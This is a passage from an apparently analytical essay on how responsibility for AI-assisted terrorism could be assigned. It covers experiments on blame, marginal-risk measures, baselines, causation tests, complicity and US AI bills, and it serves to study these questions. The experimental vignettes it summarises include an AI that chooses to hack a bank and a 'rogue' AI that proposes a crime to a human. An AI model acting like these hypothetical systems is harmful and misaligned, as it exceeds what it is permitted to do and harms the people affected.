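| 2, low agency | Henry orders the hack; AI does it | 82 / 87 / 81 | 62 / 47 / 52 | – |
| 2, medium agency | Henry asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 / 50 / 42 | 80 / 74 / 69 | – |
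| 2, high agency | AI chooses the goal and the hacking | 48 / 49 / 41 | 78 / 73 / 69 | – |
| 3, roles swapped, low | AI orders the hack; Henry does it | 84 / 87 / 76 | 56 / 57 / 65 | – |
| 3, roles swapped, medium | AI asks for money; Henry chooses hacking | 93 / 94 / 81 | 27 / 26 / 32 | – |
| 4, low agency | Henry orders the hack; developer ignored its tests | 86 / 88 / 71 | 54 / 49 / 53 | 78 / 78 / 81 |
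| 4, medium agency | AI chooses hacking; developer tested too little | 38 / 36 / 25 | 73 / 68 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 62 |

The results support Hart and Honoré's view that choice is important. In the low-agency condition of the second study, participants thought the hack would have been about equally unlikely without Henry as without the AI, yet they rated Henry 20 points higher for causality. They were evidently using something besides a but-for test. When the AI chose the means instead, they rated the AI higher. Carro and Lagnado think autonomy explains the difference, since people may see an AI that follows orders as having little freedom to refuse. Earlier research with two humans found that people usually rate the one who carries out the act as more of a cause than the one who instructs him.

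When the AI had chosen to hack, letting it choose the goal as well didn't raise its ratings. Its initiative mattered much more when Henry did the hacking. The AI's causality score was then 27 if it asked only for money and 56 if it named the crime and the bank, and its blame score rose from 26 to 57. This second comparison is the closest the experiments come to level 4, and it suggests that people hold a proposal against the AI that made it, even when a human freely acts on it. The match is loose, however, because the AI in that vignette was a "rogue" system seeking money for its own political campaign, and Henry had no criminal plan until it gave him one.

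The fourth study is evidence against the view that ordinary people blame only the criminal. Participants gave the developer who ignored its tests 78 for both causality and blame, close to the malicious user's 86 for causality and 88 for blame. Only the difference in blame was statistically significant. They rated the developer higher than the user for foreseeability. Adding the developer did not significantly reduce the malicious user's causality or blame ratings, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of responsibility. Only the innocent user in the medium-agency version was clearly judged less harshly when the developer was included.

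The developer's ratings were about as high when it tested too little as when it ignored the results. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that companies have an incentive not to discover how people could misuse their models, because they would then have to admit that they knew the risks when they released them. Judging by these ratings, avoiding that discovery would do little to protect a company's reputation. But the developer behaved badly in both versions, and Carro and Lagnado did not test a version in which it took reasonable care.

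Their fifth study, with 80 people in each condition, split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and an agentic tool that carried it out. When Henry ordered the crime, he scored 89 for causality, the language model 52 and the tool 57. The last two scores were not significantly different, even though the language model only supplied a plan. However, the plan went to another piece of software, not to a person who could have decided against carrying it out.

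### An experiment on the test case

Every vignette is about bank hacking, so the harm is financial and nobody dies. None of them matches the test case, in which the human sets the goal and acts while the AI supplies the method. In the low-agency story, the AI does the hacking. When the roles are swapped, Henry does the hacking, but the AI gives him the idea and no help with the method.

An experiment on the test case would keep the terrorist's intention and actions the same and vary the system's help from level 1 to level 5. Researchers would tell participants whether he could have found the material elsewhere, since they would otherwise guess. Some groups would read about a careful developer and others about a careless one. Other groups would read the same story with a human adviser or a library book in place of the chatbot, to show whether people were reacting to the help itself or to its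 coming from an AI. The outcome should also vary, from no attempt to deaths. By Carro and Lagnado's calculation, comparing two groups takes about 64 people in each to detect a medium-sized difference reliably, so the fifteen combinations of level and outcome alone would need about 960 participants.

Even a perfect version of this research would measure only what people think. Carro and Lagnado describe their approach as "descriptive rather than prescriptive". The averages also hide considerable disagreement. In the low-agency condition of the second study, for example, the AI's causality ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings like these could help a lawyer predict a jury's decision, and they bear directly on Hart and Honoré's claim to have described the ordinary concept, but they can't show that this concept assigns responsibility correctly.

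In the medium-agency story, Henry's causality score fell from 51 to 25 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components instead of one, even though he made the same request in both versions. The later vignette also left out his political plans, and that may account for part of the drop. The result is still a reason for caution, because neither his plans nor the number of software components changes what he did.

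## The view that only added capability counts

People who hold the counterfactual view compare an attack with what the same terrorist could have done without the AI system, and they hold the system responsible only for the difference. If he would have been just as likely to succeed using library books, they don't hold the system responsible, however alarming its answer looks. But if the system made a capable attacker out of someone who lacked the skills, they assign it a large share of the responsibility for the deaths, even though he alone chose to kill.

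The record keepers might list both cases, and under Hart and Honoré's rule the terrorist's free choice would make the terrorist, not the system, the cause of the harm in both. The counterfactual view counts only the case in which the system added capability. It appeals to people who have to decide where to direct safety work, because restricting a system that adds no capability doesn't save anyone.

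### From open models to company policies

In AI policy, the idea became prominent through a dispute about open models. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and run the model on their own computer. The developer can't take the copies back and usually can't see how people use them. By 2023 researchers had reported that such models could give accurate information about pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Others replied that the information was already on the internet.

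Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the two sides were talking past each other because few studies had measured marginal risk, the extra risk of misuse that open models bring compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. An earlier policy brief had urged the same comparison, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024).

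Their method has six steps. An analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, estimates the risk that exists without open models, lists the existing defences, gives evidence of the extra risk, considers how easily defenders could respond to it, and states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They added that an incomplete study was not necessarily wrong, but did not by itself show that open models had made society less safe.

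Comparing a model with existing tools can still show that it adds considerable risk. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have long had tools for this and defenders can use the same models. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, even though Photoshop could already produce them, because open models made the job much easier for people with no skill.

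*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to open models. It treats the added risk as minimal if a model only replicates abilities that people can already get cheaply and easily, and it reserves the heaviest scrutiny for open models that overtake the best closed ones. It also criticizes most evaluations for still not comparing models systematically with such a baseline.

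Companies now apply the idea to their closed models too. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this generally sensible. Catastrophes are rare, so their absolute probability is very hard to estimate, but a comparison can be informative even when nobody trusts the absolute figures.

### Three ways to measure the difference

Let p0 be the terrorist's chance of success without the system and p1 his chance with it. There are three common ways to compare them:

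- the difference, p1 − p0, which is uplift as defined earlier;
- the ratio, p1/p0;
- the excess fraction, (p1 − p0)/p1, which is the share of successes with the system that would not have happened without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.4%. The difference is 0.4 percentage points, the ratio is 1.4, and the excess fraction is 0.4/1.4, or about 29%. If 1,000 such people each made one attempt, 10 would succeed without the system and 14 with it, so four of the 14 successes would be extra.

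A regulator will probably care most about the difference, because it gives the number of extra attacks for a given number of attempts. A court looking back at one attack will care more about the excess fraction. Researchers often prefer the ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure because it is easy to understand and has no units, so researchers can compare tests that use different scales.

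The ratio becomes infinite when p0 is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that the system has let someone do something they could not do at all before, and call for the highest level of scrutiny. But a rise from zero to one chance in a million also has an infinite ratio. A regulator who looked only at the ratio would rank it above a rise from 10% to 50%.

The ratio can also be misleading. Vaccaro and colleagues define it as performance with the system divided by performance without it, and "performance" can be a score that experts give to a written plan. A plan with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to work, and it will not work at all if its one remaining mistake is fatal.

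### Why doubling the chance matters in court

In most civil cases the person suing has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, which means a probability above one half. Suppose the victims' families have to show that the attack would have failed without the system. If the terrorist is typical of the thousand people in the example, the probability that they are right is the excess fraction:

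(p1 − p0)/p1 = 1 − p0/p1 = 1 − 1/ratio.

This is above one half exactly when the ratio is above 2. The families would therefore lose every case at a ratio of 1.4, even though four attacks in 14 would not have happened without the system, and win every case at a ratio of 2.1, even though nearly half of the attacks would have succeeded anyway.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that the system never ruins an attempt that would otherwise have worked. But a chatbot can give bad advice, so suppose it spoils three of the ten attempts that would have succeeded without it. If 14 people still succeed with its help, only seven of them would have succeeded anyway, and the system is a but-for cause of the other seven successes. The ratio is still 1.4, but the probability of but-for causation has risen from 29% to 50%. A ratio above 2 is therefore enough to pass the test, but it isn't necessary.

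The terrorist also has to be typical of the group. Suppose that 100 of the thousand people have scientific training, and nine of them succeed with or without the system. Of the 900 novices, one succeeds without it and five with it. The totals are still ten and 14, but the excess fraction is zero for a trained attacker who succeeds and 80% for a novice who does. Lawyers on each side would therefore have reason to argue about which group the terrorist belonged to.

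The formula also assumes a fixed number of attempts. If easy access to the system leads another 500 people to try, and they too have a 1.4% chance, there will be 21 successes instead of ten. More than half of the attacks would then depend on the system, even though the ratio for each attempt is still 1.4. Finally, the formula measures only whether an attempt succeeds, so it leaves out cases where the system makes an attack happen sooner or kill more people.

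### A chain of stages

The earlier example multiplied an attacker's chances at four barriers. Take a chain with different invented chances, 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies probabilities in this way for biological attacks. Each number is the chance that someone who has passed the earlier stages will pass the next one, so the multiplication is exact even if the stages aren't independent.

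If an AI system makes the first stage certain, the terrorist's overall chance of success doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, an increase of only 0.1 percentage points. A company could report that its system added one success per thousand attempts, a critic could report that it doubled the danger, and both would be accurate. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

| Invented case | Without system | With system | Difference | Ratio | Excess fraction |
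|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example | 1% | 1.4% | 0.4 points | 1.4 | 29% |
| Four stages, first made certain | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 points | 2 | 50% |
| Four stages, each chance up by half | 0.1% | 0.51% | 0.41 points | 5.1 | 80% |
| A skilled team | 40% | 50% | 10 points | 1.25 | 20% |

The skilled team gains a hundred times as many percentage points as the attacker whose first stage became certain, but has the lowest ratio of the four. A safety test that flags only large ratios would probably miss the team's gain. In the third row, the system gives moderate help at every stage instead of perfect help at one. Raising the chance of success at each of the four stages by half multiplies the overall chance by about five. A long level 3 conversation could plausibly work like this, and testing each stage separately might not show a large increase at any of them.

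Perfect help at one stage can multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1 divided by the chance of success at that stage. The limit is 2 for a stage with a chance of 0.5 and 10 for a stage with a chance of 0.1. Anterola and colleagues therefore think that even very large gains in information may not raise the overall chance much while physical and practical barriers remain. They consider this reassurance temporary because automation may turn some practical barriers into problems that information can solve.

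The simple product can also make attackers look weaker than they are. It gives each stage a single chance, as if there were one way through, but an attacker who fails by one route may be able to try another. For a stage with two independent routes, Anterola and colleagues' formula is

chance of passing the stage = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b),

where a and b are the chances for each route. If both are 10%, the chance of passing the stage is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. Putting 0.19 in place of one of the 0.1s in the chain nearly doubles the total before any AI system has helped. The routes may not be independent, though. If both require a skill that the terrorist lacks, failing at one makes failure at the other more likely, and the true figure is closer to 10%. Anterola and colleagues say that experts still dispute how far the routes can replace one another.

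Oddly, on this view a system bears a smaller share of the responsibility for what a terrorist does if he has an alternative route, even though that route makes him more dangerous. Suppose a system doubles the chance of success on one route from 10% to 20%. If that is the only route, his chance of passing the stage doubles. If he also has a second, independent route with a 10% chance of success, his chance of passing the stage rises from 19% to 28%, a ratio of less than 1.5.

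### Which world to compare with

The value of p0 in these calculations depends on the baseline. Companies and researchers have used at least four:

- **The tools of 2021.** OpenAI's biological threshold for help to novices uses this baseline, as Anterola and colleagues report.
- **No generative AI.** Anterola and colleagues choose this for their own model of biological risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also begins with the risk in the absence of language models, which it estimates from historical frequencies, case studies and expert review.
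- **Other public sources.** Amazon's framework looks for help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search.
- **Models already released.** Microsoft includes open models among the tools that an attacker already has.

The first two are fixed, but the other two change over time. Even "internet search" is no longer reliably a comparison without AI, since search engines now put AI-written answers above their results. A volunteer in the group without AI may read one of these answers without noticing that a language model wrote it.

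*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises developers for using inconsistent baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terrorist has a 1% chance of succeeding with the tools of 2021, 1.4% with a rival's chatbot and 1.5% with the new model. The new model multiplies the chance by 1.5 compared with the 2021 tools, but by only about 1.07 compared with the rival's chatbot. If two companies had equally capable models and one published the first figure and the other the second, a reader would think one model was much safer.

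The right baseline depends partly on the question. A government that wants to know how AI has changed the risk of bioterrorism should compare today with the world before AI. If a company wants to know whether withdrawing its model tomorrow would save anyone, it has to consider what a terrorist would use instead. It can then reasonably compare its model with rival models, provided the terrorist would switch to one of them.

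Williams and colleagues examine that condition using nearly the same test case, a terrorist who wants a model's help with a biological weapon. A company might argue that it can relax its safeguards because a rival's equally capable model has weaker ones. For the risk to stay the same, the terrorist must know that the rival's model will help him, he must be able to switch to it easily, and he must gain nothing by using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a terrorist might use the most famous chatbot even if a more obscure one would help him more.

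By their count, at least six of the 13 organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to rivals' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI's framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only if the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI also had to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta's framework counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model might count as critical, because the other could enable the same scenario.

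### When the baseline moves

A baseline that includes every earlier model rises each time somebody releases a better one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terrorist starts with a 1% chance of success and that each new model makes him 10% more likely to succeed than the last did.

| Models released | Chance of success | Ratio to previous model | Ratio to the original baseline | Excess fraction from the original baseline |
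|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 32% |
| 8 | 2.14% | 1.1 | 2.1 | 53% |
| 12 | 3.14% | 1.1 | 3.1 | 68% |

Each of the twelve companies in the table can correctly say that its model is only slightly more helpful to terrorists than what was already available, since none saw a ratio above 1.1. But by the eighth model, a terrorist's chance of success has more than doubled, and by the twelfth, AI is a but-for cause of about two in three successful attacks.

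The table shows exponential growth, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns could easily follow from using existing models as the baseline. It warns especially about open models, because a company can withdraw a closed model when the total risk becomes too high, but nobody can recall downloaded weights. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* likewise warns that each model may look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

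European transport regulators have a similar-looking rule, a French principle known as GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the best existing one. But a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model adds to those already in use. GAMAB also requires each new system to meet the existing standard of safety and doesn't allow a little more danger each time. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

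A new contribution to risk can also look small because the existing risk is already high. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post about AI risk in general, imagined three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. Two of them already make a disaster 96% likely, so the third adds only about three percentage points despite being just as reckless. The post itself objects to marginal risk becoming an accepted standard, because it can justify risks that nobody should take.

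Companies could also lower their safety standards without intending to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks and concluded that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time. The least careful company would in effect set the baseline for the rest.

The obvious remedy is a fixed baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes fixed baselines and marginal risk as the two approaches that developers take. But measured against the original 1%, the twelfth company in the table appears to have tripled the danger, even though most of the increase came from the eleven earlier models. The comparison also becomes more artificial every year, as fewer people remember how to work with only the tools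 of 2021.

Companies could publish both figures. The ratio to a fixed baseline would measure how far the total had risen, and the ratio to existing models would measure how much of the latest rise came from one company. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the total, and a company that assesses only its own models is badly placed to do so.

### "They could have found it elsewhere"

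The counterfactual view is most familiar as the claim that a terrorist could have found the same information elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar comment about the Las Vegas explosion. Often the text is available elsewhere, but the person in question could not have found it.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) state the objection in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They argue that language models may reduce the time, skill, judgment or tacit knowledge that a non-expert needs to turn scattered information into a workable plan. People learn tacit knowledge by doing and find it hard to write down.

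Saving time can matter even if the terrorist would eventually have learned everything without the system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he needs 18 months without the system and six months with it, and that each month there is a 5% chance that police catch him or he gives up. His chance of lasting 18 months is 0.95^18, or about 40%, while his chance of lasting six months is about 74%. The system nearly doubles his chance of lasting long enough to learn it all, even though he could have found the same information elsewhere.

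Correcting errors can have a larger effect. If a plan has five steps and a novice gets each one right 70% of the time, he completes all five about 17% of the time. A tutor who catches half of his mistakes raises his chance of getting each step right to 85% and of completing all five to about 44%. A book can help him write a plan, but it can't check his draft. Gupta and colleagues' trial measured help with writing a plan from scratch separately from help with improving a plan the volunteer had already written.

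Defenders of the view can accept all of this. They count time, skill and corrected mistakes whenever these make p1 higher than p0, and Kapoor and colleagues counted that kind of help in the case of fake sexual images. But defenders reject the assumption that easier access to information must produce more successful attacks. Kapoor and colleagues note that information may not be a major barrier to biological attacks, and that stronger defences may lie at later stages. In the four-stage example, a terrorist who learns everything he needs still fails 998 times in a thousand.

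This is a good reply to people who treat any frightening answer as proof of danger. It doesn't support the claim that the terrorist could have found the instructions elsewhere, because that claim is only about whether the text exists. A company that relies on the counterfactual view has to estimate what the person would have achieved without its system, which is extremely difficult in biology. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues put their modern base rate at effectively zero. They describe the probabilities in models of these attacks as structured expert judgments that nobody can check against real cases.

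Experiments can help, but they can't practically measure p0 and p1 directly. Even if it were legal and ethical to let people try, researchers would need more than 11,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 1% to 1.4% by the usual statistical standards. Real trials use much smaller groups and safer tasks, so a result of "no significant difference" may mean only that the trial was too small. Vaccaro and colleagues instead want researchers who claim safety to use equivalence tests, which check whether any effect falls within limits chosen in advance. They argue that missing a dangerous system is worse than raising a false alarm.

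That is a choice about who bears the burden of proof, and the counterfactual view doesn't settle it. If critics must prove uplift, a developer benefits whenever p0 is unknown. If developers must prove there was no uplift, they may have to restrict useful systems that never helped anyone do harm. Requiring critics to prove uplift seems tolerable for ordinary fraud. But for a weapon that could kill thousands, the developer should have to produce the evidence, since it has the model, the logs and the money for trials.

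### Help that adds no capability

Some contributions don't change the terrorist's chance of success but still look like involvement. At level 4, the system might propose a different target that is exactly as easy to attack as the one he had in mind. His capability is unchanged, so the uplift is zero, but different people die. A defender of the view could correctly reply that the system affected which harm occurred, but they would then be giving up the idea that only added capability counts.

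Under the counterfactual view, a level 5 agent likewise bears almost no responsibility for placing orders that the terrorist could easily have placed himself, even though the agent did part of the work. The view also makes responsibility depend on luck. If a novice and a skilled terrorist ask the same question and receive the same level 3 answer, the system may be responsible for a large share of the novice's attack and none of the skilled terrorist's, though the developer did the same thing in both cases.

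## The view that a material contribution is enough

Suppose the terrorist gets the same complete instructions from two chatbots and a library book, and uses all three, though any one would have been enough. If the first chatbot had refused, he would have carried out the same attack using the other two sources, so the first chatbot was not a but-for cause of the deaths. The same is true of the second chatbot and the book. On a strict but-for test, then, none of the three sources helped cause the attack, even though he could not have carried it out without instructions.

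Philosophers call this overdetermination. It is awkward for the counterfactual view too, because each source adds nothing to what the other two provide. Supporters of the material contribution view can say that all three sources contributed, but they have to explain how to recognise a contribution whose removal would change nothing, and how small a contribution must be to count as trivial.

### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

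In 1985, the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the best-known test for a material contribution, called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition passes if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually existed and were together enough to produce the harm, and the rest of that set would not have been enough.

In the test case, one such set contains the terrorist's intention, materials, skill and opportunity, along with the first chatbot's answers. The set is not enough without those answers. The second chatbot's answers could replace them, but are not in this set. Each of the other two sources belongs to a similar set of its own, so all three sources are causes.

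American courts met the same problem in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held the railway liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have done the same damage alone. Many American courts later used "substantial factor" as a general test. California's standard jury instruction describes a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial.

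British courts usually speak of a "material contribution". In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker fell ill after breathing dust from two sources at work, only one of which was his employer's fault. The House of Lords held the employer liable because dust from that source had contributed more than negligibly to the illness. The case better fits a terrorist who learns a little from each of several sources than one who has three complete sets of instructions.

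If the terrorist receives instructions from both chatbots but follows only one set, the unused set is not a cause, but investigators may never find out which set he followed. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could show whose asbestos had caused their cancer. The House of Lords allowed claims against employers who had materially increased the risk, but treated this as an exception. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, sought to make harms traceable in the first place. Under the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), developers would have had to take reasonable care to ensure that critical harms could be "accurately and reliably attributed" to their models.

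Criminal courts can be stricter. In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court reversed a dealer's conviction for supplying heroin that resulted in a death, because prosecutors had shown only that the heroin contributed to the death along with other drugs. The Court required but-for causation, but it did not decide whether that requirement applies when each of several causes would have been enough on its own, as with the two chatbots and the book.

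The NESS test counts many things as causes. The terrorist's chemistry teacher may qualify, and so does the spell-checker that corrected the address on a crucial order. Passing the test can therefore establish that a chatbot's answer contributed to the deaths, but not that the contribution was material.

### One third each

A measure from computer science offers a way to grade contributions. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, start from the thought that someone who votes for the winner of an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than someone who votes for the winner of a 6–5 election. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

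1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the score is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. Something that is not a cause at all scores 0.

The attack would depend on the first chatbot only if the second chatbot refused and the book were missing. Those are two changes, so k is 2 and the first chatbot scores 1/3. The second chatbot and the book also score 1/3. The terrorist scores 1, because the attack already depends on him.

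The total of these scores varies from case to case. It is 2 in this example and 6 in the 6–5 election, where each of the six winning voters scores 1. A court would therefore need another method to divide compensation among several companies.

A source that the terrorist never used scores 0, but its availability can lower the score of the source that was used. Chockler and Halpern discuss Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that records only who threw, both of them are causes. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy is a cause, and Chockler and Halpern give her 1/2 and Billy 0. By the same reasoning, if the terrorist followed one chatbot and left an equally good book unopened, the book would score 0, and its availability would reduce the chatbot's score from 1 to 1/2.

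Every further copy of the instructions lowers the score. If 99 other sources were available, the chatbot would score 1/100. This gives defenders of the view one way to dismiss level 1 as trivial, since text that is all over the internet has many substitutes. But the score depends on how those substitutes are counted. A company's lawyer would count every website separately, while the victims' lawyer would count the whole web as one source and get a score of 1/2.

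Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, accepts that two closely related models of the same event can give different answers, and that there may be no right one. He considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents the world. That is reasonable for philosophers but less helpful to a company that wants to know, before releasing a system, whether its contribution would count.

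The measure also doesn't reflect how much help a source gave. If the attack depended on the spell-checker's correction, the spell-checker scores 1, three times the score of a chatbot that supplied complete instructions. A patient tutor and a photocopied page score the same if they are equally replaceable. The formula measures how close a cause came to being decisive, which is not what most people mean by a material contribution.

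Chockler and Halpern also deliberately left out intentions and the alternative actions open to a person, and they say that moral judgments need both. In their example, President Truman was clearly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but deciding whether he acted wrongly requires looking at what else he could have done.

They do add a separate measure for what a person knew. A person's degree of blame is roughly the degree of responsibility they should expect their action to have, given what they know. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but none of them knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

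Suppose a company sees a 1% chance that a certain user will carry out an attack with its chatbot's answers. If he does, it is equally likely that the chatbot was his only source (a score of 1) and that he had two other equally good sources (a score of 1/3). The average score is 2/3, so the degree of blame is 0.01 × 2/3, or about 0.007. If the user has described his plans, and anyone who read the conversation would put the chance of an attack at 50%, the degree of blame rises to about 0.33, although the chatbot's answers are the same. Halpern points out that legal arguments may depend on what someone should have known, so a company couldn't necessarily keep the lower figure by not reading the conversation.

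Some evidence suggests that people judge responsibility in this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment in which people played a triangle-counting game and then rated each player's responsibility for the result. Chockler and Halpern's approach predicted the ratings better than a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct one. But no player in the game chose to harm anyone, and choice made a large difference to the ratings in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories.

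### Helping someone who chooses to kill

Accomplice law has never required but-for causation. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge had sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man whom others were hunting. The state's Supreme Court found the judge an accomplice to the murder. It held that making the killing easier was enough, even if the man would have died anyway. Three philosophical accounts of complicity differ over what else it requires.

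Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, regardless of how much difference their own part makes. One example is the bombing of Dresden, where so many aircraft took part that no single crew made a noticeable difference. His account handles overdetermination easily, but it doesn't cover the chatbot or its developer. A chatbot, as usually understood, has no intention to take part in a killing, and the developer intends to sell a useful product. At level 5, the agent places the orders the terrorist asked for, but that is weak evidence that it has adopted his goal.

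John Gardner, who wrote the encyclopedia entry on causation, took a different approach in *Complicity and Causality* (2007). He argued that accomplices, like the main wrongdoers, contribute causally, but through the main wrongdoer's own acts. Both the chatbot's answers and the developer's decision to release it can contribute in this way. But Gardner thought that accomplices must make a difference. This brings back the puzzle of the two chatbots and the book, unless making one of several sufficient contributions counts as making a difference. An accomplice must also be capable of doing wrong, so the developer could be one, but the chatbot probably couldn't.

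The account closest to the developer's situation is *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) by Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. They argue that a helper is complicit if they voluntarily contribute to a wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. The helper need not share the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes the complicity worse. The helper's blame depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible they are for helping, and how much their help contributes. Lepora and Goodin apply this to humanitarian organisations whose aid also reaches killers in refugee camps. Like AI developers, those organisations help large numbers of people for good reasons and know that a few of them are dangerous.

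Whether a developer meets the knowledge condition depends on what the condition requires it to know. A developer knows that some users will try to misuse its system, but rarely which ones. If its monitoring has flagged the terrorist and nobody has acted, the developer looks much more like the Alabama judge, although it still doesn't want anyone to die.

A chatbot might seem to meet a knowledge condition even if it has no intentions. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) examines formal definitions that combine causation with a condition about the agent's beliefs. In one example, several assassins meet that condition if each believed that shooting was more likely to cause the outcome than not shooting. A language model can write that its instructions would make an attack more likely. It is disputed whether the model believes what it writes, but its developer can believe it in the ordinary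 sense. For now, complicity therefore gives a reason to look at the developer and its staff, but hardly any reason to blame the system itself.

### Counting the steps to the harm

In *On Defining "Killer AI"*, published by the Mercatus Center, Summers and Coronado (2023) ask when a "virtual" AI system, one that can't act physically, is directly responsible for injury or death. Their proposed answer depends on how many "subsequent reactions" must follow the system's output before anyone gets hurt, not on intentions. They consider the system directly responsible if that number is below a threshold, which rises with the severity of the potential harm.

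A reaction is a step that depends on the step before it and requires a decision by someone or something outside the system. Summers and Coronado discuss an experiment in which a researcher repurposed a drug-discovery algorithm, which produced 40,000 candidate chemical weapons in six hours. They count two reactions, making the weapon and using it, before any of these candidates could kill. Involuntary mental states don't count as reactions. Summers and Coronado count one reaction in the case of Molly Russell, a British girl who took her own life after social media algorithms had shown her content that romanticised suicide.

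They sort potential harms into four classes: injury to one or a few people, injury to many, death of one or a few, and death of many. Their only numerical threshold is that one reaction always makes the system directly responsible. Otherwise, they want a group of developers, academics and legislators to decide case by case, and they argue that some vagueness would help the group consider different viewpoints.

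The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require a baseline, so the availability of the second chatbot and the book doesn't excuse the first chatbot. It also becomes stricter as AI systems take over more of the work, since fewer human decisions separate the output from the harm.

The number of reactions barely separates the five levels, though. At levels 1 to 4, the terrorist still has to make the weapon and release it, which is two reactions. At level 5, the agent orders supplies, but Summers and Coronado treat acquiring materials as part of making the weapon, so the count is still two. It would fall to one only if the agent could get the whole weapon made without another outside decision.

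Suppose, using invented numbers, that the thresholds for the four classes are 2, 3, 4 and 5. Two reactions are well below the threshold for a biological weapon, so a chatbot that had repeated a public web page would be as directly responsible as one that had coached the terrorist for weeks. Raising the threshold would not separate the two cases, and with a threshold of 2 neither chatbot would be directly responsible. The rule depends only on what happens after the output, while the five levels differ mainly in what the output contributed.

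The count also depends on how someone describes the attack. Summers and Coronado combine sub-steps into one reaction when none of them has to come before another. But a person has to acquire materials before using them, so by that standard, making the weapon should count as at least two reactions, and moving it to the target could be another. A company could make its system look less responsible by describing the same attack in finer detail.

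Adjusting the threshold to the severity of the harm makes more sense as a rule for precautions than for responsibility. A system that could contribute to thousands of deaths deserves scrutiny even if many steps lie in between, but the scale of the harm doesn't show that the system contributed more to any particular death.

### "Enable" and "contribute" in the statutes

Legislators in California and New York have described the link between a model and a disaster in several ways. The table sets out five texts, including New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act at three stages.

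| Text | Link to the harm | Exclusion for public information | Clause on intervening human actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | "caused or materially enabled" | If "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from other sources | None in the definitions |
| RAISE Act, first version, March 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | None | Activities must have made the harm "substantially easier or more likely" |
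| RAISE Act, as passed, June 2025 | "caused or materially enabled" | None | "Substantial factor", foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and preventable |
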